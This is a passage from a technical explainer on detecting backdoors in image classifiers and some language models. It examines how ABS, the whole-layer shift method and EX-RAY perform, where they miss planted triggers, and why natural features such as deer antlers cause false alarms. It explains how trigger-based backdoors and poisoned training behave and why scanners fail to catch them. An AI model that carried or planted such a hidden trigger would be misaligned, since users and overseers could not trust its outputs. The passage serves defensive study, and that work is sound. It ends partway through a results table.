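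In that experiment, they tried to force the backdoor to spread out by training it into a clean network while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. The real trigger again worked on more than 99% of images. In one backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the best trigger that ABS could build worked on 22% of images, compared with 21% in the clean version. In the other, the rates were 56% and 58%, so ABS had no basis for telling either backdoored network from its clean version.

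Both experiments show that the scanner as a whole failed, but not where. Stimulation may have ranked the right neuron too low, or ABS may have had the right candidate and failed to find its trigger. Limiting the weights also doesn't guarantee a backdoor spread across many neurons. A neuron in the later layers of VGG16, one of the networks in the test, can have 4,608 inputs, so changing each weight by 0.01 may add up to a large change in its activation. Directly measuring how strongly the trigger activates each neuron would settle the matter, but the user of a suspect network can't do that without knowing the trigger.

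### Moving a whole layer

One response is to keep the consistency test and drop the restriction to single neurons. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the smallest change to the whole next-to-last layer that sends every available clean image to one label. If h_i is the layer's activations on image *i*, and w_k holds the weights that feed label *k*, they find the shift s with the smallest length such that

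(w_k − w_j) · (h_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image *i* and every other label *j*.

The condition requires label *k* to score at least as high as every other label on every image after the same shift. It serves the same purpose as ABS's minimum over images, since the image that is hardest to move determines how large the shift must be.

In the example with 50 neurons, raising one neuron by 100 is a shift of length 100. Raising all 50 by 2 has the same effect on the target score, but the shift's length is only √(50 · 2²), about 14. The whole-layer method finds this shorter shift, and the trigger also works by raising many neurons slightly. The problem is convex, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point as it does in Neural Cleanse. On a CIFAR-10 network, Iwahana and colleagues found that the shift for the target label closely matched the change in activations that the real trigger caused.

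They then flag a label if its shift is unusually short compared with the other labels' shifts. A very distinctive benign class could also have a short shift, and the calculation may find a shift that no image can produce. Changing many neurons together removes the one-neuron assumption but still doesn't distinguish a trigger from a strong benign feature.

### Stimulating features in language models

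Researchers have applied similar tests to language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that continue an English text in French or German if it ends with a particular phrase of three Latin words. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. They could then strengthen or remove one direction, as ABS does with one neuron.

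In the larger of Antoun and colleagues' two models, the best single directions at one layer were equally good at recognising the French and German triggers, each scoring 0.946 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But when directions were stimulated, the most effective one for French made 95% of English texts without a trigger continue in French, while the most effective one for German made only 7% continue in German. The researchers suggest that German is harder to induce because the model saw so little of it in training. A test that stimulates one direction at a time at this layer would therefore have found the French backdoor but probably missed the German one.

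Removing components from a model doesn't show what stimulating them individually would do. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports that removing 0.42% of the components examined in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was enough to disable a backdoor. The backdoor therefore needed something in that small group, but a group of components can be necessary together even if stimulating any one of them does nothing.

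Even in the successful French result, the direction that makes the model write French may belong to the backdoor or simply to the model's knowledge of French. Earlier work on the same models had found that the triggers use the components that normally produce French and German. Because Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger, they were able to compare texts containing it with ordinary translation requests, to exclude directions that were active in both.

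## Testing a suspect neuron by reverse-engineering a trigger

Stimulation shows how a neuron would affect the label scores at a given activation, but perhaps no image can produce that activation. For example, ABS selects both of the similar-looking neurons in the backdoored MNIST network as candidates. But the available images raised the benign neuron's activation only to 1.8, while a poisoned image raised the compromised neuron's to 10.4.

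Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Training on poisoned images made the compromised neuron raise the target label's score, so at least one input, the trigger, produces the activation that has this effect. The benign neuron's effect at high activations may be a by-product of weights that were never tested at those activations during training.

In Seddik and Seddik's single-neuron model, poisoning creates the trigger detector, which agrees with this account of compromised neurons. If the trigger is unrelated to the features of the two classes, doubling the trigger's strength makes the detector's contribution on a triggered example 16 times as large, compared with four times for a purely linear model. But the account doesn't cover every benign neuron. Training also produces neurons that detect antlers, and pictures of deer activate them.

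The way ABS handles convolutional layers makes unrealistic activations more likely. Each detector in such a layer runs over the whole image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023) point out in *AGNES* that the ABS source code sets every activation in a feature map to the same value, which they say no real image would do. Their scanner changes only selected positions in the map. They also warn that ABS's candidate lists contain many neurons that never lead to a trigger.

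### Confounding

ABS therefore searches for an input that activates each candidate neuron. Liu and colleagues expect this search to fail for most benign neurons because of confounding, where several neurons respond to the same part of the input and no change to the input can change the activation of one without affecting the others. Stimulation doesn't reveal this confounding because it holds the rest of the layer fixed.

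Suppose a digit network has a neuron A that responds to a horizontal stroke at the top of the picture and a neuron B that responds to a horizontal stroke anywhere. A feeds label 7 with a weight of 0.5, and B feeds it with a weight of −0.5. A top stroke of brightness p gives both neurons an activation of 2p, so their effects cancel. Stimulation can set A to 20 while B stays at zero, which adds 10 points to label 7, but no stroke can do the same. If a backdoor also makes A respond to a corner pixel that doesn't affect B, the pixel can raise A alone, so an input could add those 10 points.

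In the MNIST comparison, the benign neuron's activation stayed low on the available images. This isn't direct evidence of confounding, because the comparison doesn't show that other neurons kept the activation low or that a specially constructed image couldn't raise it.

### The search for an input

ABS stamps a pattern on the image through a mask, using the same formula as Neural Cleanse, and adjusts both by gradient descent. For an original image x and an altered image x′, it minimises

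w₁ · (change in the other neurons) − w₂ · (candidate's activation) + w₃ · (mask size) − w₄ · SSIM(x, x′).

The candidate's activation has a minus sign, so raising it lowers the loss. The penalty on changes in the other neurons covers the rest of the candidate's layer. It favours inputs that change the candidate and leave its neighbours alone, as stimulation did artificially. If the mask size exceeds a preset limit, ABS adds a much heavier penalty, which strongly steers the search towards masks within the limit. SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two images look, from −1 to 1, and matters mainly for image filters.

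None of these terms involves a label. Neural Cleanse searches for misclassification, whereas ABS searches for a high activation and then checks whether misclassification follows. If it does, that is some evidence that the neuron and the label are connected. According to Liu's notes on the released code, the version for the TrojAI competition also rewards a higher score for the target label. That improves the search but weakens the evidence about the neuron, because the pattern can now cause the misclassification without acting through that neuron.

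The cost function also differs slightly from its stated purpose. Liu and colleagues say the search should bring the candidate neuron's activation into the range that stimulation identified, but the formula rewards higher activations without limit. In their airplane-and-car illustration, the car score peaks when the neuron's activation is near 70, so a search that pushed it far beyond 70 could miss the peak.

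The default weights are 0.0001 for w₂, 50 for w₃ and 10 for w₄. On backdoored Network in Network (NiN) models, the average success of the patterns stayed at 98% when Liu and colleagues varied w₂ from a hundredth of its default to a hundred times the default. Changing w₃ by similar factors made no difference either. ABS therefore needs little tuning, but the penalty on the neighbours may also have little effect. With w₁ fixed, w₂ sets the balance between raising the candidate's activation and keeping its neighbours still, and a ten-thousandfold change in that balance didn't affect the success rate. The test would be more informative on clean networks, where confounding is supposed to stop the search, but Liu and colleagues report it only for backdoored ones.

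### Searching for an image filter

A photo filter changes pixels throughout an image by amounts that depend on the image, so a fixed pattern can't reproduce it. Liu and colleagues used two Instagram filters as triggers. Nashville makes a photograph yellowish and increases its contrast, while Gotham turns it black and white with a bluish tint.

To find such triggers, ABS replaces the pattern and mask with a simple transformation that combines each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it, because many filters depend on these local values. ABS then searches for the best weights for the combination. The rest of the procedure is the same.

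The SSIM term stops the search from changing the whole image to activate the neuron. Success depends more on this term's coefficient than on the others. Average success was 98% at the default of 10 but fell to 25% at 100 and 10% at 1,000, presumably because the search then left the images almost unchanged. The method covers only filters that a single layer of weights can describe.

### From a pattern to a verdict

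ABS builds each pattern from 30% of the available images and tests it on the rest. The attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger, or REASR, is the share of test images that the pattern causes the model to classify as the target label. With one image for each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, ABS builds the pattern from three images and tests it on seven, so a single test image changes the score by about 14 percentage points.

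The published scores suggest that Liu and colleagues may have scored the patterns on all the images, including the ones used to build them. The highest scores for clean CIFAR-10 networks are 60% and 80%, which are possible with ten images but not with seven. For German road signs, which have 43 labels, the highest clean scores are 33%, 53% and 65%. These match 14, 23 and 28 images out of 43, and a test set of 30 or 31 images could not have produced all three. If all the images were used, the scores would partly reflect how well a pattern fits the images it was built from.

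A high REASR alone does not establish that a neuron is compromised, so ABS also calculates the score for 100 randomly chosen neurons and flags the network if a candidate's score is an outlier among them. Comparing neurons within the same network is useful because typical scores vary. Qiu and colleagues found lower scores for ResNet18 than for VGG16, and lower scores for road signs than for CIFAR-10. However, they report that the released program uses a fixed cut-off of 88%.

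Liu and colleagues published the raw scores because the final verdicts depend on the settings of the outlier rule. In their comparison with Neural Cleanse, the "detection rate" of 97% or more that they give for ABS on CIFAR-10 is an average of REASR scores, whereas the Neural Cleanse figures are the share of backdoored networks it flagged.

### Results on 321 networks

The main evaluation covered 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks across seven architectures and six datasets. Liu and colleagues trained 170 of the backdoored networks and took the other seven from earlier studies. The triggers for those 170 were five coloured patches, two faint pixel changes and the two filters. ABS received one image per label and tried ten candidates per network, with patterns limited to 6% of the image.

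| Images | Backdoored networks | REASR by trigger type | Clean networks | Highest clean REASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92 | 90–100% | 80 | 60–80%, depending on architecture |
| German road signs | 70 | 93–100% | 60 | 33–65%, depending on architecture |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 9 | 90–100% | 1 | 20% |
| VGG-Face (face recognition) | 2 | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Faces, classified by age | 1 | 100% | 1 | 38% |
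| American road signs | 3 | 77–98% | 1 | 5% |

The lowest score for a backdoored network was 77%. This network locates and identifies American road signs in street scenes, and its trigger is a picture of a bomb. Liu and colleagues say triggers are usually harder to reconstruct for such networks than for ordinary classifiers. The network's clean counterpart scored only 5%, but a fixed cut-off of 88% would have classified the backdoored network as clean.

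The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10. Two of the 20 clean VGG networks reached 80%, ten points below the lowest score for a backdoored one, though most of the 20 scored below 65%. Some patterns that scored high in clean networks look like deer antlers. The last four datasets in the table show wider gaps, but each has only one clean network. The highest score among 20 networks will usually exceed the score of a single one, so testing more clean networks would probably have narrowed those gaps.

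In the backdoored networks, the recovered patterns look very similar to the planted triggers, though some are in a different part of the image. Liu and colleagues found that these triggers work anywhere in the image, so a recovered pattern's position depends only on where the search began.

### How far the search moves each neuron

Liu and colleagues also compared candidates that led to a good trigger with those that didn't. They counted a candidate as confirmed if its REASR was within five percentage points of the highest in the same network. The table gives the increase in activation as a multiple of the original value, so 1 means the activation doubled.

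| Images | Network | Rejected candidates | Confirmed candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 7.6 | 102 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 5.76 | 10.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 0.83 | 4.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 1.38 | 5.15 |
| German road signs | NiN | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| German road signs | VGG | 2.44 | 14.8 |
| German road signs | ResNet110 | 0.6 | 4.98 |
| German road signs | LeNet | 0.27 | 0.86 |
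| ImageNet | VGG | 36.6 | 245.6 |
| VGG-Face | VGG | 16.7 | 26.3 |
| Faces by age | Small convolutional network | 8.2 | 20.3 |
| American road signs | Fast-RCNN | 0.51 | 3.7 |

The confirmed candidates rose more than the rejected ones in every row, by a factor of about 1.6 to 14. But no single threshold would work for all the networks, because the rejected ImageNet candidates rose by 36.6 times their original value, more than the confirmed candidates did in ten of the twelve rows.

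A small increase in activation can also be enough. In LeNet, the confirmed neurons' activation less than doubled, yet the highest label score rose from about −75 to 88. Patterns built from rejected candidates raised that score only from about −69 to −60.

Liu and colleagues interpret the smaller increases as a sign of confounding. This is plausible, but they grouped the neurons by whether their patterns worked, so some difference was to be expected. They don't report how much the neighbouring neurons' activations changed, which would have tested the explanation directly. In the face recogniser, the search raised even rejected candidates to almost 18 times their original activation, so something other than a failure to raise activation must have kept those patterns from working.

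### What a working pattern proves

A high REASR means that one pattern makes the network give many different images the same label. If the test images are varied enough, that is a real weakness in the network, whatever its origin.

The evidence that the candidate neuron is responsible is less complete, because the search penalises changes in other neurons but doesn't forbid them. A scanner could check this by stamping the pattern on an image while holding the candidate at its activation on the unstamped image. If the original label returned, the pattern would depend on that neuron to change the label. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

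Successfully reverse-engineering a trigger also does not show that somebody planted it. The argument from confounding assumes that benign neurons share their inputs with many other neurons. This assumption is weakest for a distinctive feature that is easy to draw in a few pixels, because such a feature can activate its detector without much effect on the rest of the layer.

### Why a search may fail

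A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one because ABS may have chosen the wrong neurons. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoored TrojAI network in which stimulation ranked the compromised neuron 134th. ABS tried the top ten and found no trigger. The finding is more credible because the lead author of ABS co-wrote the paper.

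They also ran ABS on the training sets of the first four TrojAI rounds, where it classified 67%, 62%, 71% and 79% of the networks correctly. The last three results are poor, since a scanner that labeled every network clean would have scored about 67%, 67% and 78% in those rounds, based on the network counts Liu and colleagues give in *EX-RAY*. Some of the backdoors were label-specific, which ABS was not meant to handle, and its errors included false alarms as well as missed triggers.

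Shen and colleagues' scanner searches for triggers in short rounds instead of committing to a short list at the start. It spends most of its time on the labels whose trigger patterns are shrinking fastest and occasionally tries others at random. The basic version classified 90%, 76%, 79% and 82% of the networks correctly. The scanner chooses among labels instead of neurons, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the more flexible selection.

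The result also depends on the starting images. Liu and colleagues tested ABS without any real images by reconstructing one picture per label from the network itself. Three of 23 backdoored NiN networks then had a REASR below 80%, although all had scored at least 90% with real images. The reconstructed pictures produced unusually high scores for their own labels, and in some cases the search for a trigger couldn't overcome those scores.

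Researchers have had similar difficulty getting from an internal change back to an input in language models. Qin, Hua and colleagues first looked for a direction in a model's activations that produced the backdoored behaviour, without using any text containing the trigger. They then tried to identify the trigger by comparing this direction with features from a sparse autoencoder. They recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

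The clearest evidence that a failed search can mislead comes from varying the limit on trigger size. Liu and colleagues planted triggers of seven sizes in CIFAR-10 networks and searched for each one under seven size limits. The two smallest triggers, covering 2% and 4% of the image, had a REASR of 100% under every limit. The table gives the REASR for the other five, with all sizes as shares of the image.

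| Trigger size | 2% limit | 4% limit | 6% limit | 10% limit | 14% limit | 19% limit | 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 23% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14% | 13% | 23% | 33% | 60% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 19% | 15% | 25% | 58% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 35% | 40% | 65% | 75% | 98% | 100% |

With a limit of 2%, the 6% trigger scored only 8%, which would have given a user no reason to suspect a backdoor. Raising the limit to 4% brought the score to 83%, and at 6% it reached 100%. A limit smaller than the trigger can still be enough. The 10% trigger scored 100% with a 6% limit, perhaps because part of the trigger was enough to activate the neuron. But with the same limit, the 14% trigger scored 33%, well below the highest scores of clean CIFAR-10 networks.

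In ABS, stimulation is independent of trigger size but the search for a trigger is not, although Liu and colleagues describe the method as independent of it. In this experiment, the search worked reliably when its size limit was at least as large as the trigger, with no score below 85%, but the user of a suspect network doesn't know how large the trigger is. In the main evaluation, most of the triggers covered about 6% of the image, which was also the limit.

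A generous limit on trigger size causes false alarms. In the second TrojAI round, the polygon-shaped triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. *EX-RAY* reports that the number of clean networks ABS wrongly flagged rose sharply as the limit increased, and at 3,200 pixels it could exceed 400 out of 552. A larger pattern has more room for real features of the target label. In the extreme case described by Liu and colleagues, if a picture of another class replaces 80% of an image, almost any classifier will report that other class.

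## Deer antlers and other false alarms in models with no known backdoor

ABS built antler-like patterns for clean CIFAR-10 networks. Liu and colleagues limited these patterns to about 61 of an image's 1,024 pixels, yet the most effective ones made a network classify 80% of images as deer.

### Antlers in clean networks

Liu and colleagues trained these networks themselves, so they knew the networks were clean. They trained 20 of each architecture, each from different random starting weights and on a random 90% of the training images. Only two of the 20 VGG networks reached 80%, and most scored below 65%. The highest NiN score was also 80%, and none of the ResNets scored above 60%.

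Liu and colleagues attribute this to the antlers on most CIFAR-10 deer, which some networks come to rely on heavily. The spread of scores suggests the dataset isn't the only cause. All 20 VGG networks were trained on almost the same deer images, so chance must have affected either how much each one relied on antlers or how easily ABS found a pattern. Liu and colleagues also identified the antlers by eye. Covering the antlers in real deer photographs and measuring how far the deer score fell would have tested their explanation directly.

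*Universal Soldier* (2023), which presents another trigger-search method, reports similar behaviour in a small digit classifier with one backdoored label. For the clean labels, the search tended to find features unique to each digit, because clean labels have no other features to find. For the backdoored label, it found the trigger, which was stronger than the simple strokes of a digit. *Universal Soldier* cautions that road signs and larger datasets may contain class features strong enough for the search to produce patterns about as small as a trigger.

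The 80% figure is also imprecise. If ABS scored the patterns on all ten images, as the published numbers suggest, 80% means eight images. A pattern that works on eight of ten randomly chosen images could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The released program's 88% cut-off would then mean nine images, so one more misclassified image would have caused a false alarm. According to Liu's notes, the program saves patterns that score above 80%, so a user can check them for natural features such as antlers.

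Liu and colleagues call such an alarm "partially true" because the feature can make the network misclassify other images.

### When a pattern has to fool only one class

An antler pattern can pass as a universal trigger only if it makes the model classify airplanes, frogs and trucks as deer, but to pass as a label-specific trigger it may only have to work on cats. This is much easier, especially when the two classes already look alike. Shen and colleagues give the example of a dog's nose that makes a network classify cats as dogs. They say scanners rarely confuse natural features with universal backdoors, although the antlers come close to being an exception.

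Liu and colleagues tested ABS on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with ten label-specific backdoors. Each trigger made the model misclassify images of one class as the next class in the dataset's order, so cats were labeled as deer and deer as dogs. The real triggers worked on 93.7% of images on average. One image per label was no longer enough to test the patterns, because a trigger meant for cats has little effect on trucks, so they added five more per label. The table gives the REASR for each target label.

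| Target label | Backdoored network | Clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100% | 17% |
| Car | 100% | 33% |
| Bird | 100% | 33% |
| Cat | 100% | 17% |
| Deer | 100% | 100% |
| Dog | 100% | 50% |
| Frog | 100% | 17% |
| Horse | 100% | 0% |
| Ship | 17% | 0% |
| Truck | 100% | 17% |

The clean network's deer label scored as high as nine of the ten planted backdoors, and its pattern again looked like antlers. No cut-off could flag those nine without also flagging the clean network. ABS also missed the backdoor that turned horses into ships, which scored no higher than several clean labels.

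Even the count of nine successes may be too high by one. The backdoored network scored 100% for deer, but so did the clean network, which had no trigger to find. The score therefore doesn't show whether ABS recovered the planted trigger or another set of antlers.

All the scores are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that ABS tested each pattern on six images. With so few images, a natural feature can appear more powerful than it is. A pattern that works on 70% of cat images has a 12% chance of working on all six.

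A label-specific scan also has more chances to raise a false alarm. A ten-class network has ten possible target labels but 90 pairs of victim and target, and a network for 43 road signs has 1,806 pairs. If each search independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, ten searches would wrongly flag about 10% of clean networks, and 90 searches about 60%.

### Thirty downloaded models

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from the Caffe model zoo, a public collection of trained networks. Fifteen sorted faces into eight age groups, and fifteen classified them as male or female. The researchers didn't know whether any of these models contained a backdoor, so they had no known answers to check the scan's results against.

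ABS built its patterns from one image per label, again limiting each pattern to 6% of the picture. This time the researchers tested the patterns on 1,000 randomly chosen images, which reduces the sampling error of the highest scores to about one percentage point.

| Task | Lowest REASR | Median | Second highest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 11% | 26% | 57% | 88% |
| Gender | 55% | 71% | 83% | 86% |

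The highest-scoring age model classified 88.1% of the images with its pattern as people aged 25 to 32, 31 points above the next age model. The highest-scoring gender model classified 85.9% as female, only three points above its nearest peer. Because of these gaps, Liu and colleagues considered the age model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty" and gave less weight to the gender model, although the two results are about equally suspicious on their own.

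The anomaly index from Neural Cleanse, applied here to models instead of labels, gives a similar result. An index above 2 counts as abnormal, and the age model has an index of 6.0 and the gender model 1.7. But two other age models, which scored 55% and 57%, also exceed 2, with indices of 2.8 and 3.0. Either three of the fifteen age models are suspicious, or the cut-off is too low for scores that vary this much.

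The number of labels probably explains much of the difference between the two groups. If half of the 1,000 faces belonged to women, a gender model would classify about half of the images as female even with a useless pattern. The published percentages appear to include these images, since no gender model scored below 55%. If they do, and if the pattern left all the women classified as female, a score of 85.9% would mean that the pattern changed the result for about 72% of the men. With eight equally common age groups, a useless pattern would score about 12%, close to the lowest age scores of 11% and 12%.

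Comparing models is especially useful for gender because comparing two labels within one model can't work. Qiu and colleagues proved that Neural Cleanse gives every two-label model the same anomaly index. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both sizes are equally far from it, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and Neural Cleanse would pass all fifteen gender models even if they had backdoors.

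Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, propose a test that needs neither other labels nor other models. For each image in a class, they find roughly the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. They then measure how often that change also works on another image of the class. They call the average of this rate the expected transferability, or ET, and prove that

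ET = ½ + ½ · (P_both − P_neither).

Here P_both is the probability that, for two random images, each one's change works on the other, and P_neither is the probability that neither does. In the remaining pairs, only one of the changes works on the other image, so these pairs contribute one half on average. In an ordinary class, the smallest changes are usually specific to each image, which keeps ET at or below ½. A backdoor provides one small change that works on nearly every image, which pushes ET above ½. Xiang and colleagues support this with experiments, but the cut-off depends on how ordinary classes usually behave. A small natural feature that is effective on most images could also push ET above ½.

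### Why standing out doesn't prove tampering

The two highest-scoring VGG networks also stood out from similar models, even though Liu and colleagues knew nobody had tampered with them. The age model's lead is larger, but that may only mean the model relies more heavily on some natural feature.

The comparison also assumes that the peers are alike. Liu and colleagues trained their own clean networks with one recipe per architecture, but they don't report how the downloaded models were trained. Architecture alone can make a large difference, as Qiu and colleagues' tests showed with the gap between VGG16 and ResNet18.

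Differences in training settings can also cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared the weights of suspect language models with those of clean models built from the same base. The test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was a quarter as high as the rest. Rescaling the weight changes to the size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoored model in that experiment. A similar correction for the age models would require knowing how they differed.

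Liu and colleagues treat the age model's accuracy as further evidence. It classified 71.2% of test images correctly, compared with an average of 75.3% for the others, so its score is unlikely to be the result of a generally broken network. But normal accuracy fits a natural weakness as well as it fits a backdoor. For example, if ages 25 to 32 were the most common group in the training data, the network might choose that group whenever a pattern made a face hard to read.

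Proving tampering would require evidence such as poisoned training images, a clean copy of the model that lacks the weakness, or a recovered pattern that training on normal faces couldn't explain. The scan provided only the pattern, and Liu and colleagues published it without saying what it might depict.

### Looking for the pattern in genuine images

Liu and colleagues propose that future versions of ABS check whether the recovered pattern occurs in clean images of the target label, since a network could learn to associate such a pattern with the label without a backdoor. The scanner would dismiss the antler alarm because antlers occur in genuine photographs of deer, but it would still flag a yellow rectangle as a trigger for the airplane label.

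They don't describe how to do it. Comparing pixels would work badly, because antlers vary in shape and appear in different parts of the picture. *EX-RAY* develops the idea by comparing features inside the network instead.

The scanner would also need more than one image per label. If a natural feature appears in 10% of a label's photographs, the scanner would need 29 photographs for a 95% chance that at least one contains the feature. With fewer, it could easily misclassify a rare natural feature as foreign.

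The attacker may also choose a natural object as the trigger, which is a more serious problem. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face recognisers in which a bandana activates the backdoor. The check would still work if the target person never wore a bandana, because no genuine photograph with that label would contain one. If the target often wore one, the scanner would find bandanas in the genuine photographs and dismiss a real backdoor.

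Similar objects can also set off such a backdoor by accident. In the paper, retraining the networks with added, correctly labelled photographs of people wearing five other bandanas made accidental activations much rarer but didn't eliminate them. If the buyer's clean images came from the same collection, they would show bandanas on many people, perhaps including the target. The scanner should therefore check whether the object is more common under the target label than under the others.

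Supposedly clean images from the seller could also contain the trigger. Shen and colleagues describe clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the malicious feature to training images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. If the seller supplied some of these images as samples, the scanner would find the trigger in what looked like genuine examples of the label. Images the buyer collected independently would avoid this problem.

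The check can also flag a clean model as backdoored. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a paper on models that analyse computer code, attributes natural backdoors to accidental correlations that a network learns as shortcuts from harmless training data. These correlations may not exist in other data. If most of the ship photographs in a training set came from one website and carried its logo, a network could learn to recognise ships partly by the logo. A buyer's own photographs of ships wouldn't contain the logo, so the check would wrongly flag it as an attacker's trigger.

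## Two nearly identical road signs and a comparison with natural class differences

Model 123 from round 2 of the TrojAI competition is a clean network that classifies invented road signs. Two of its classes are blue octagons that differ only in a small symbol at the centre. When ABS searched for a pattern that would make the network classify the first octagon as the second, it produced a small patch resembling the second sign's symbol. ABS and Neural Cleanse both reported a backdoor.

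Model 7 from the same round does have a backdoor, triggered by a purple polygon. The pattern that ABS recovered is much smaller than the sign, but the symbol in model 123 is small too, so a scanner that judges patterns by size can't separate the two cases.

A network that classifies both octagons correctly has to respond strongly to the symbol, because nothing else distinguishes them. According to *image-classification-aug2020*, the round 2 documentation from NIST, the US standards institute, all 1,104 networks are more than 99% accurate. Each network distinguishes 5 to 25 of 600 possible signs, so some networks could easily have two very similar signs.

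Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY to tell such cases apart. It checks whether a pattern recovered by another scanner changes the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes.

### Exchanging features between images

EX-RAY splits the network F at one layer, usually the second-to-last convolutional layer. The part up to that layer, g, turns an image into a set of feature maps, and the rest, h, turns the feature maps into a label, so F(x) = h(g(x)). A mask M holds one number between 0 and 1 for each feature map. For an image x_v of the victim class V and an image x_t of the target class T, the mask has to satisfy two constraints:

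h(M · g(x_v) + (1 − M) · g(x_t)) = V

h((1 − M) · g(x_v) + M · g(x_t)) = T.

In the first line, the target image receives the victim image's features wherever the mask is 1, and the network must classify the result as V. The second line describes the opposite exchange. A mask value of 0 leaves a feature map unchanged, and a value of 0.4 mixes in 40% of the other image's map. The differential mask is the smallest M that meets both constraints.

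*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed version of the work, explains the idea with faces. If a network distinguishes two people only by their noses, exchanging the noses swaps the names it gives them. Exchanging the mouths as well produces the same swap but is unnecessary, so the mouths don't belong in the mask.

To find the mask, EX-RAY minimises

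sum(M) + w₁ · ce₁ + w₂ · ce₂,

where ce₁ and ce₂ are the classification errors for the two exchanges. Each weight is large while its error is above a threshold and small once the error falls below it. The search therefore gives priority to making both exchanges work and then concentrates on shrinking the mask. It starts with every value at 1, which exchanges all the features and so must swap the labels, provided that the network classified both images correctly.

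One mask has to work for a whole group of images. With ten images per class, there are 100 possible pairs, so EX-RAY saves time by pairing the images at random and using each one once.

The method computes two masks this way. It gets the class mask by comparing victim images with target images, and the trigger mask by comparing victim images with copies of themselves that carry the recovered pattern. In model 123, the two masks overlap a lot because the pattern and the second octagon differ from the first octagon in much the same features. They overlap little in model 7, where most of the features that the purple polygon changes don't help distinguish the two signs.

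### Why the exchange has to work in both directions

A change can turn a victim image into a target image either by adding something typical of the target class or by hiding something typical of the victim class. Finding the features that cause the switch may therefore not be enough.

Take a made-up network with two features, a red border found only on victim signs and a star found only on target signs. The network chooses the target label when

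1 + 3 · star − 3 · border

is positive. A victim sign has a border and no star, so it scores −2. A target sign has a star and no border, so it scores 4. Adding a star to the victim sign raises its score to 1, and so does removing its border. If features can only be exchanged whole, a one-way class mask needs just one of them, and the search might choose the star. Now suppose that a scanner's pattern works by covering the border. Its mask contains only the border, so the two masks have nothing in common, and a clean network looks backdoored.

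In the opposite direction, adding a border to a target sign lowers its score only to 1, and so does removing its star, so both changes are needed to turn it into a victim sign. The two-way class mask must therefore contain both the star and the border, so it includes everything in the trigger mask.

Liu and colleagues found a real case in a clean network from round 3. The recovered pattern resembled the symbol on the target sign. The one-way masks nevertheless shared only one entry, while the two-way masks overlapped heavily.

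### Measuring the overlap

If M₁ is the class mask and M₂ the trigger mask, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural when

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > 0.8 · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂)).

The left side adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature. The right side is 80% of the size of the smaller mask. The table shows this calculation for one class mask and two possible trigger masks in a network with five feature maps.

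| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Map 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Trigger mask A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Shared by class mask and A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Trigger mask B | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Shared by class mask and B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The overlap for A is 2.0/2.0 = 1, so EX-RAY treats that trigger as natural. For B it is 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09, so EX-RAY treats that trigger as injected.

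Dividing by the smaller mask lets a pattern count as natural even if it reproduces only part of the difference between the classes. The drawback is that a planted trigger is more likely to overlap by accident with a class mask that has many features.

Two masks can also look different when they have the same effect. The random pairing and the small number of images add noise, the search may stop at a local optimum, and a network may have several groups of features that can each change the label. EX-RAY therefore includes a cross-check that swaps the masks. It uses the class mask to exchange features between victim images with and without the pattern, and the trigger mask to exchange features between victim and target images. It tests each mask in both directions, for four tests in total. If the network gives the intended label more than 80% of the time in all four, EX-RAY treats the trigger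 as natural even if the overlap is low.

A network is judged clean only if all its recovered triggers seem natural, so one misjudged trigger is enough to cause a false alarm. ABS produced an average of 8.5 triggers per network, and EX-RAY took about 12 seconds per trigger.

### Results in three TrojAI rounds

Liu and colleagues ran ABS on the networks from rounds 2 to 4 with a generous limit on trigger size so it would miss few backdoors, then used EX-RAY to remove false alarms. They tested polygon and filter triggers separately against the same clean networks, and also tested a few networks trained on ImageNet. The accuracies below are calculated from the counts.

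| Networks | Backdoors found by ABS | Still found with EX-RAY | False alarms by ABS | Left with EX-RAY | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 | 71%, 88% |
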